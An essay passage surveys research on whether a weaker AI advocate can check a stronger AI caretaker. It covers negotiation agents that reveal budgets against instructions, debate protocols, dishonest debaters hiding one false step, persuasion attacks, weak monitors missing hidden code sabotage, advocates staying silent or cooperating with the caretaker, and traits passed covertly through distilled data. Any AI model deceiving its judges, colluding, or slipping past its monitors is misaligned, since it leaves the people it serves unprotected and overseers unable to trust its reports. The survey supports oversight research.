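The study has clear limits. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues and spending money from their employer, and both models came from the same developer. Participants were randomly assigned a model, but the agents chose which deals to make, so Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities. People may also overlook losing $2.50 on a second-hand lamp but notice a loss on a house. But the woman would be less able to notice a loss than the participants were, because they saw the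 results of all four markets before answering the survey, while she would see only what her own advocate had got for her.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated sales of cars, electronics and real estate. The study compared sales between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, its strong agent, with sales in which a weaker model took one side. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, while weak sellers earned 9.5 per cent less on average, and the worst of them 14 per cent less. Some weak models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, agreed to prices above its user's budget about 12 per cent of the time. Many buyer agents had been told not to reveal their budget unless necessary but did so when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. An advocate would harm the woman in the same way if it revealed the lowest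 compensation she would accept.

In a larger study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same developer, the more capable one took the larger share of the gains, but capability was a poor guide between developers. When buying from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, another GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent of the gains, while the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. Alibaba's most capable model was the worst seller of the three developers' flagships and kept only 27 per cent of the gains against the other two.

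Patience mattered far more than capability. Each side had a discount factor δ, so that a profit π agreed in round *t* was worth

π × δ^(t−1).

A profit agreed in the third round keeps 81 per cent of its value for a side with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, but only 16 per cent for a side with a δ of 0.4. In the negotiations between OpenAI's stronger and weaker models, where each side knew both discount factors, buyers got about 67 per cent of the gains when they were the patient side and about 26 per cent when they were the impatient one, a gap of about 40 points. Swapping which side had the stronger model moved the split by about 17 points. If this carries over to housing, a better advocate would only partly offset the advantage that a caretaker able to wait for years has over an eighty-year-old woman.

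These experiments probably understate what a caretaker could do with its advantages, because the models they tested are poor at using leverage. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a buyer facing a much more patient seller should get about 13 per cent of the gains according to bargaining theory, but the AI buyers got 40 per cent because all nine models drifted towards an even split. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes models that conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told agents what the other side valued, and the agents understood it but did not reliably use it to get better terms. Weak parties currently benefit from this poor bargaining, but it would be unwise to expect it from a far more capable system.

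*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents: guaranteeing everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. Certification could help two neighbours who want to trade a parking space, but it can't help the woman against a caretaker, because no agent of similar ability is available to her. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users, which suggests that an advocate can be useful even if it is less capable than the system it deals with.

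An advocate may face a different disadvantage when it bargains with people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), experimenters presented some players as AI, and those players earned less than others, even when described as delegates acting for humans. If several households and their advocates had to agree on a common position, people might leave a client out of the deal because an AI was speaking for her.

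### What a weaker advocate can check

One of Liang and Xu's results suggests that a weaker agent need not lose at some kinds of work. The least capable models in their study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable models never did in the main comparison. But checking whether a contract loses money takes only arithmetic, and a simple program that did the sum before signing would have stopped all of those deals, however clever the other side was.

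*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this task saturation, the point beyond which more intelligence no longer improves performance. One of its examples is a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player, even a child facing a superintelligence, can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever number the opponent adds, the first player can add the number that brings the two to 5.

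Parts of the woman's case are like this game. Counting how many people in the caretaker's records were over seventy-five is a saturated task, and so is comparing the date on a notice with a legal deadline. Checking a formal mathematical proof is another, since a short program can test every step, whoever wrote it. Even when checking work takes some skill, it is often easier than producing it. A commenter under Greenblatt's post estimates that a program that takes ten hours to write might take one hour to review and a few minutes to run and test. An advocate can do all of this only if it can see the records and they are genuine.

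Computer scientists have tried to work out how far such checking could go. In what AI safety researchers call a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If one side claims that a million-step argument is sound, the other picks out a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest side with limited computing power can beat a dishonest side with unlimited computing power, while the judge looks up only a few facts. This is the most encouraging theoretical result for a weaker advocate, but it depends on the honest side having enough computing power to do its own part of the work.

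*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest side could take advantage of that condition by breaking its argument into many small claims, so that exactly one is false and neither side can find out which. In the paper's example, someone says that the product of two large primes is itself prime, and splits this into a million claims, each stating that there is no factor within a certain range. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the claims must be false, but the test doesn't show where the factors lie. An advocate could likewise have good evidence that the conclusion of a caretaker's planning model is wrong and still be unable to name the faulty step. The paper's partial remedy is a form of debate in which the second side estimates how likely each claim is to be true and does not have to find the false one.

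Experiments with real models have had mixed results. Most have two strong models argue before a weaker judge, so they don't test an advocate that is weaker than its opponent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems, a second copy of it endorsed or criticised the answer, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing.

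*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models and found that an extra rebuttal did help, especially when the judge was weak. In either case, an advocate would do best to point to an error that others can confirm, such as an input on which a program fails. In a housing case, the error might be a record that lists a resident as content a month after her death.

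If people review the caretaker's decision, hearing the other side matters a great deal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar areas of science and technology. Listening to a single AI expert argue for one of the statements did not help them (accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent), but reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. A caretaker that explains its decision to a panel of citizens is like the single expert, and adding a capable advocate turns the explanation into a debate. However, the debaters were equally capable, and a weaker advocate might help the panel less.

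The results were worse when weaker AI models took the judge's place. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, possibly by chance, and most models gained little. This matters for the woman's advocate, which has to act as a judge whenever it decides whether to believe the caretaker. Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI could keep a stronger one in check. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1 point in 11 games. For a 400-point gap in general ability, with a chain of intermediate models where that improved the odds, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 per cent for judging debates and 10.0 per cent for finding sabotage hidden in computer code. Larger gaps lowered both rates. The figure for debates is close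 to the 50 per cent a judge would get by choosing between two debaters at random.

### Where the more capable system wins

An advocate is most vulnerable when nothing outside the conversation can settle who is right. Some evidence supports Kulveit's fear that the government's copies would persuade his representative to change its position. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models were better at persuading other models. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) exposed nine models to three rounds of misleading arguments on factual questions, and the best, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27 per cent of cases. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), 82.5 per cent of the changes in the smallest model's stated beliefs came after the first persuasive message.

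These were old or small models, and training can help. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* also reports that GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6 per cent of the time after training on persuasive attacks, but the Llama models tested stayed below 14 per cent after the same training. An advocate could also become too stubborn. If it never changed its mind, the caretaker could not mislead it, but it would also ignore the caretaker's valid corrections.

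Forecasting is just as hard for an advocate. The caretaker predicts that the woman will be content in the apartment next year, and nobody can verify that today. If the caretaker has better data and methods, its forecasts will usually be better than the advocate's, and a reviewer who knows this has good reason to side with it. The advocate can, however, check how many of the caretaker's predictions for earlier residents came true. If the caretaker predicted that 90 per cent of them would be content and only 60 per cent were, the advocate has a strong case without making its own forecast. If the record is good, the advocate can only argue that being content is not the same as being at home.

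The woman's advocate can therefore catch a false record, a missed deadline or a sum that doesn't add up, and tell her which of the caretaker's claims nobody has checked. But it is likely to lose an open-ended argument about whether the region needs her land, and in a negotiation over compensation it will probably get her somewhat less than an advocate as capable as the caretaker would.

### Arriving in time

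The commenter who doubted that everyone would have a loyal representative also sees a problem with Greenblatt's premise about timing. While AI is still limited, its usefulness depends on the user's skill and spare time, and someone with neither faces companies and governments whose full-time professionals use the same tools. Representatives would make up for this only once AI is so good that the user's abilities no longer matter. By then AI would also be able to do most people's jobs, and the people who most need a representative would already have lost their leverage.

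The comment describes a real trap but overstates how tight it is. People would not lose their votes or property on the day an AI could do their jobs, so a good representative might still have some years to help them use both. Greenblatt himself finds it "somewhat unclear" whether good AI advisers could arrive before much of the disempowerment has happened. He wants companies to release new models to the public more often, partly to narrow the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI that companies use internally. He also suspects that progress may be too fast for the public to react.

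### Nothing to bargain with

Finally, the same commenter supposes that everyone in the world has a loyal and capable representative, and asks what it could do for a manual worker whom robots outclass at everything. Such people "don't really have any resources to bargain with", and a representative can't change that by being clever. He asks sarcastically whether the representatives would organise their clients to march on the data centres.

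Duvenaud makes a related point with an analogy. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, where all the important business takes place. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who earnestly speak up for them. But much of the city, including some companies and governments, cares mainly about its own growth. The representatives see what is happening, but they can't create wealth as well as humans who have no monkeys to look after, so over time they become a small group with little power. Companies and the government bid huge sums for the forest or tax it heavily. Eventually, even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

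The analogy shows how someone could own property, have a loyal advocate and still be ruined. The monkeys have to live on their money as well as grow it, and Christiano described the same drain on humans who spend most of their resources on living. The woman could lose her house this way if taxes on her land rose faster than her pension, even if nobody ordered her to leave. Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy fits this pattern, and on Wiblin's podcast he added kings, who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads.

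But only some of the monkeys have representatives, and those representatives can't keep up with the rest of the city, so the story leaves out two of Greenblatt's premises from the beginning. It describes well what might happen if those premises fail, but it doesn't show that people would lose their power if every one of them had a competitive representative while people still held most of the world's wealth and votes. Duvenaud calls it only the closest simple analogy he has found, and invites people to point out where it doesn't fit.

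Greenblatt writes that the problem would be mostly solved if aligned AI representatives helped people wield "their (current) power effectively". People today own shares and houses, vote in elections and do work that others need, and a good representative could help them use this power before it loses its value. Because his argument depends on power people still have, it does not cover someone whose vote and labour no longer matter and whose house an AI caretaker can take at any time.

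## Separate developers and shared mistakes

Most of what an advocate could do for the woman depends on noticing mistakes the caretaker has missed. An obvious precaution is to get the advocate from a different company. Engineers tried something similar decades ago to protect aircraft and railways from programming errors.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions will fail together once in a million cases.

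*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million more.

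Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes one person's unusual mistakes more easily than a misconception many people share. A common teacher could not explain the shared faults they analysed, because all of these faults appeared at both universities. They did not attribute the faults to the specification either, because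 an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating it. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200-case screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake in geometry. The specification asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs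 by several companies' agents.

Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions. When three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting did little about the shared faults, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. An advocate from another company might likewise catch most of the mistakes peculiar to the caretaker but few of those that any AI system would make.

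Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then had the programs vote in groups of five. Groups that mixed models achieved only 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 per cent for groups from a single model.

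Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Part of this increase may come from the scoring, because the overlap score rises with the number of tests and unusual inputs had about twice as many. If the pattern is real, the advocate may be more likely to share the caretaker's mistakes about the woman, because few people in the caretaker's records have lived in one house for forty years.

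### How similar language models' mistakes are

Language models share wrong answers outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33 per cent, although that is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

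Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. After Kim and colleagues controlled for both factors, accurate models still agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones.

The measure covers only the questions that both models got wrong. It shows that when an advocate and a caretaker are both wrong, comparing their answers would often give no warning, but it doesn't show how often the advocate would be wrong when the caretaker is. If the two systems made different mistakes about the woman, their disagreement could prompt someone to look again, but if they made the same mistake, nothing would seem wrong.

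Consulting more systems might not help her much either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, so the 20 per cent isn't a count of mistakes, but it shows how little consulting a second or third model can add when the models produce similar rankings.

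*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined how the similarity of models' mistakes changes as models improve. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most questions for that reason alone, so the study measured only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. It sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike among the more capable models, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. The study used only multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the similarity.

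Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming, where the stronger models had more distinctive failures. For example, the failures of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped much less than those of two of the weakest models. The trend may therefore depend on the task, and it is unclear whether future advocates and caretakers will share more mistakes than today's models would. There is much stronger evidence that today's models share many mistakes.

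Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much these shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then estimated how many fully independent judges would be worth as much as the panel, using a formula from survey statistics:

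n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one judge's errors tell us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err on the same items. With nine judges and the measured correlation of 0.391,

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18.

The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges would barely help, because at this correlation the formula gives a panel of any size fewer than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

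The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member alone. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual abilities would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Panels of ten people did better, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes depending on the set of sentences, although people's majority view had also defined the right answers.

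Models' errors may be even more alike in forecasting, and the caretaker's case against the woman rests on a forecast that she will be content. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Some shared error is also unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction.

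### How much an advocate would catch

An advocate doesn't vote with the caretaker, so the number of effective votes doesn't directly measure how useful the advocate is. The woman needs to know how often her advocate would also miss a harm that the caretaker overlooks.

Suppose a caretaker misses 5 per cent of the harms its decisions cause, and an advocate working alone would miss 10 per cent. If their misses are uncorrelated, the advocate catches 90 per cent of the harms the caretaker missed. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, of all harms.

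If the misses have a correlation r, the share of harms that both systems miss is

p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q)),

where p is the caretaker's miss rate and q is the advocate's. With the correlation that Kohli measured, the calculation becomes

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.391 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.005 + 0.0256 = 0.0306.

About 3.06 per cent of all harms now get past both systems. The caretaker misses 5 per cent, so the advocate misses about 61 per cent of what the caretaker misses (0.0306 / 0.05 ≈ 0.61). Out of 10,000 harms, the caretaker misses 500. The advocate whose mistakes are uncorrelated with the caretaker's catches 450 of those, and the one whose mistakes are correlated catches about 194, even though each advocate finds 90 per cent of all harms.

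The miss rates in this example are invented, and the correlation comes from models that were wrong about a third of the time on a sentence-reading task. Nobody has measured the correlation between a real caretaker and a real advocate. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing ways to improve an advocate. Halving the advocate's miss rate to 5 per cent, with the correlation unchanged, would lower the 61 per cent to about 42 per cent. Halving the correlation instead would lower it to about 36 per cent. With these numbers, making the advocate more different from the caretaker would help slightly more than making it more accurate.

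A different developer does seem to provide some of that difference. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 models solved problems and checked one another's answers on nine sets of tasks. Checking worked better when the checker came from a different model family, and it helped less as the two models became more alike. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a similar bias in questions about medical images. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even though they didn't know who had written them.

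In the experiment closest to the woman's situation, models looked for errors in finished work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, probably all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 64 of the errors (42.7 per cent). One review by that model and one by another company's model found 85 (56.7 per cent).

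This gain required no additional reviews, but the outside model's ability may explain part of it. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small outside model, did no better than the original model checking its own work. An advocate from another company might therefore add very little if it is much weaker than the caretaker.

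If company names are a poor guide, someone choosing an advocate could directly measure how much two models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately, so the space saved measures how alike they are. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, then compared the differences between models with the wrong answers that each of the 703 pairs shared on ten separate benchmarks.

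On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error fell from 0.167 among the least different pairs of models to 0.086 among the most different, which is still above chance. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers predicted almost nothing by themselves, with figures of 0.141 and 0.139. The study didn't test whether choosing an unusual pair makes a combined system more reliable.

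*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a more direct test for AI systems that write and check software. The tester compares a checker's miss rate on flaws another system made with its miss rate on flaws somebody else planted. If the two rates are equal, the checker's errors are independent of the other system's. In the example of the 5 and 10 per cent miss rates, the advocate misses 61 per cent of the harms the caretaker overlooked and 10 per cent of harms in general, a ratio of about 6. Testers would have to repeat the comparison whenever a developer updated either model.

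Ghanem also warns that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. He is writing about human reviewers, but the warning makes sense for an AI advocate too. The advocate could talk to the woman, examine the raw records and write down its own assessment before reading the caretaker's argument.

For some tasks, the advocate can avoid shared mistakes by using a tool that isn't a language model. Ghanem recommends conventional programs and mathematical proofs wherever they apply, because they don't have a model's tendencies. A short program that counts the residents over seventy-five will not repeat a language model's misreading of the records, though someone still has to decide that this number is worth knowing.

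### When every checker accepts the same standard

Ghanem uses software to explain how even a panel with uncorrelated errors can miss harm. A checker compares a program with its specification, the statement of what the program should do. If the specification permits something harmful or leaves out an important case, a program can follow it perfectly and still do harm. Adding checkers doesn't help, because they will all correctly report that the program meets the specification.

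Ghanem cites the shared failures that Ron and colleagues found as evidence of this problem, but they only partly support him. Some did come from an ambiguous passage about angles. However, the most common fault, the wrong circle, was a plain error that a good checker could have found by comparing the program with the specification. The argument about specifications follows from what checking is, so it doesn't depend on that experiment.

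In the woman's case, the specification is the caretaker's account of what is good for her. Suppose the caretaker considers a move acceptable if the resident will be at least as content a year later. Nine advocates from nine companies could check the records, correct the forecast and agree, perhaps correctly, that she will be content in the apartment. She would still lose the house she wanted to keep, because the caretaker's standard didn't include her wish to stay.

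An advocate can avoid this limit only if its standard comes from somewhere else. Ghanem would leave authority over the specification with the people a system is meant to serve, because they are entitled to decide what it should do, even though they can be wrong. This gives the woman another reason to want a delegate, which argues for what she has decided, rather than a trustee, which might judge her interests by the caretaker's standard.

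Her own account might not be fully independent either, if the caretaker has shaped what she wants. But it can include things no one thought to measure, so a reviewer has more to weigh than her predicted contentment.

### What separate ownership still adds

These experiments all concern factual or reasoning errors, and none tests loyalty. The questions and programs had accepted answers, and a checker lost nothing by reporting a mistake. An advocate might notice that the caretaker's records are wrong but keep quiet because the advocate's developer needs the caretaker's business. In an experiment that counts only reported errors, this silence would look the same as failing to notice.

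Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. Judges can show this apparent favouritism without any loyalty to those models, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Training the judge to be more loyal to the person it serves would not correct that error.

Separate ownership mainly helps with independence of interest. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, the checker should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations could meet all three requirements and still have the same blind spots if they license the same model or train on the same public data. But managerial and financial independence would help the woman even if her advocate made many of the same mistakes as the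 caretaker.

Suppose the advocate discovers that the caretaker counted residents as content if they died in their first year. If one company runs both systems, its managers could retrain the advocate to stop asking about deaths, and the woman might never find out. A separate company would not have to obey those managers, and it might win customers by exposing a competitor's error. This protection is weaker if the advocate's company depends on the caretaker for money or computers.

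Separate ownership can stop the caretaker's developer from giving the advocate orders, but the advocate might still favour the caretaker because both acquired the same trait from their training data or because the two systems choose to cooperate.

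## Training lineage and inherited dispositions

An advocate could favour the caretaker without anyone telling it to. Suppose both systems learned in training to treat official forecasts as final, or to calm people down when they complain. The advocate would then give in too early, even if its owner had honestly promised the person it represents that it was on their side. Such a tendency is a *disposition*, and an advocate can acquire one from any model or data in its training lineage.

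### Different companies, shared ancestry

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university could put its own name on the result, even though the *weights* (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) came from Alibaba and the training examples from OpenAI's models. The case appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

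Models from different developers can also share ancestry by accident. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that text collected from the web contains more and more AI output, so a company can end up training on the output of a competitor's model.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of deliberately training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and DeepSeek drew on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, which come from four American developers. The agencies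 accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale of it here and to the ways the companies got around access restrictions.

AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice at a meeting with American officials in July. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

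The woman has the same problem whoever is right. If her caretaker ran on an American model and her advocate on a Chinese one, they would look about as independent as any pair she could find, but the advocate might have learned from the caretaker's answers. The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter the responses their models give to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. An advocate trained on such data could have faults that a company introduced on purpose, for reasons unrelated to the woman.

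### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

A developer might try to make copied data safe by deleting every answer that mentions housing, officials or the caretaker. Alex Cloud and co-authors showed in 2025 why this might not be enough, in experiments on what they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction, but it often says "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

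Cloud and co-authors found strong, consistent effects in OpenAI's models and patchier ones in models with public weights. They reported that the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very similarly. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared base matters.

In simplified form, suppose the two models start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each part of the output. If the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's output, its own weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together measures how far they point the same way:

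Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move along that direction at all. This is true whether the input is about cats or numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass to the student in real training.

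### A trait over ten generations

Vo and colleagues examined what happens when a model trained on another model's output produces the training data for the next. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, to prefer owls, using 90 examples for each. Each copy then wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter. That model wrote lists for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations.

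When asked to choose an animal, the first three models mentioned owls in every answer. The share fell to 55.6 per cent after one step and 21.1 per cent after ten. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. Most of the drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and the decline was much slower after that.

The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original's in the direction typical of the owl-loving models. By the tenth generation, about 57 per cent of the shift remained in one of the later layers. The researchers then removed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that Qwen normally receives before a conversation. The tenth-generation models no longer mentioned owls in any of their 180 answers, but the internal shift was still there on every question. When they added these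 shifts to the original model's activity, still without a system prompt, the original named owls in up to 18.9 per cent of its answers.

So a model can carry a trait that its behaviour doesn't reveal. The percentages generalize less well, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains based on how many of their lists passed the filter. In a fourth chain, the trait disappeared at the first step because the teacher answered mostly in words, which left the student almost nothing to train on. All the models also shared one base model. Still, several rounds of distillation between a caretaker and an advocate would not justify assuming that the advocate had lost the caretaker's dispositions.

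### Does the effect depend on how developers train?

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* is the number of independent directions in which it can change each part of the model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

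They also found that the transfer depended heavily on the system prompt. One group of student models trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a prompt that called them ChatGPT. When they were tested with the same prompt, 97.9 per cent of their answers contained "wolf", compared with 0.9 per cent under Qwen's usual prompt.

Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputed the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number lists, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning passed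 on the preference strongly too. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect, so the number of different examples seems to matter.

This convincingly answers the claim that the effect needs LoRA. It also means that an advocate's developer can't rely on full fine-tuning for protection when the data is plentiful, and the campaigns that the American agencies describe involved millions of exchanges. Nief and colleagues' finding about system prompts has held up better, and Vo and colleagues saw the same thing when the owl preference disappeared in their experiments.

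The other disagreement is about transfer between models with different bases. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of small experiments with number lists and compared each student with control students trained on neutral numbers. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14 per cent did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. The effect does occur across architectures, but it is usually small, and the strongest cases often came after training so long that the students got worse at ordinary language.

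*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning may be weaker between unrelated models because part of what the student copies is specific to the teacher's internal workings. Tang and colleagues also tried a method that gets around this limit, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models. In 13 of the 30, it passed more strongly than it did from a teacher with the student's own base. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when no animal appears in the text.

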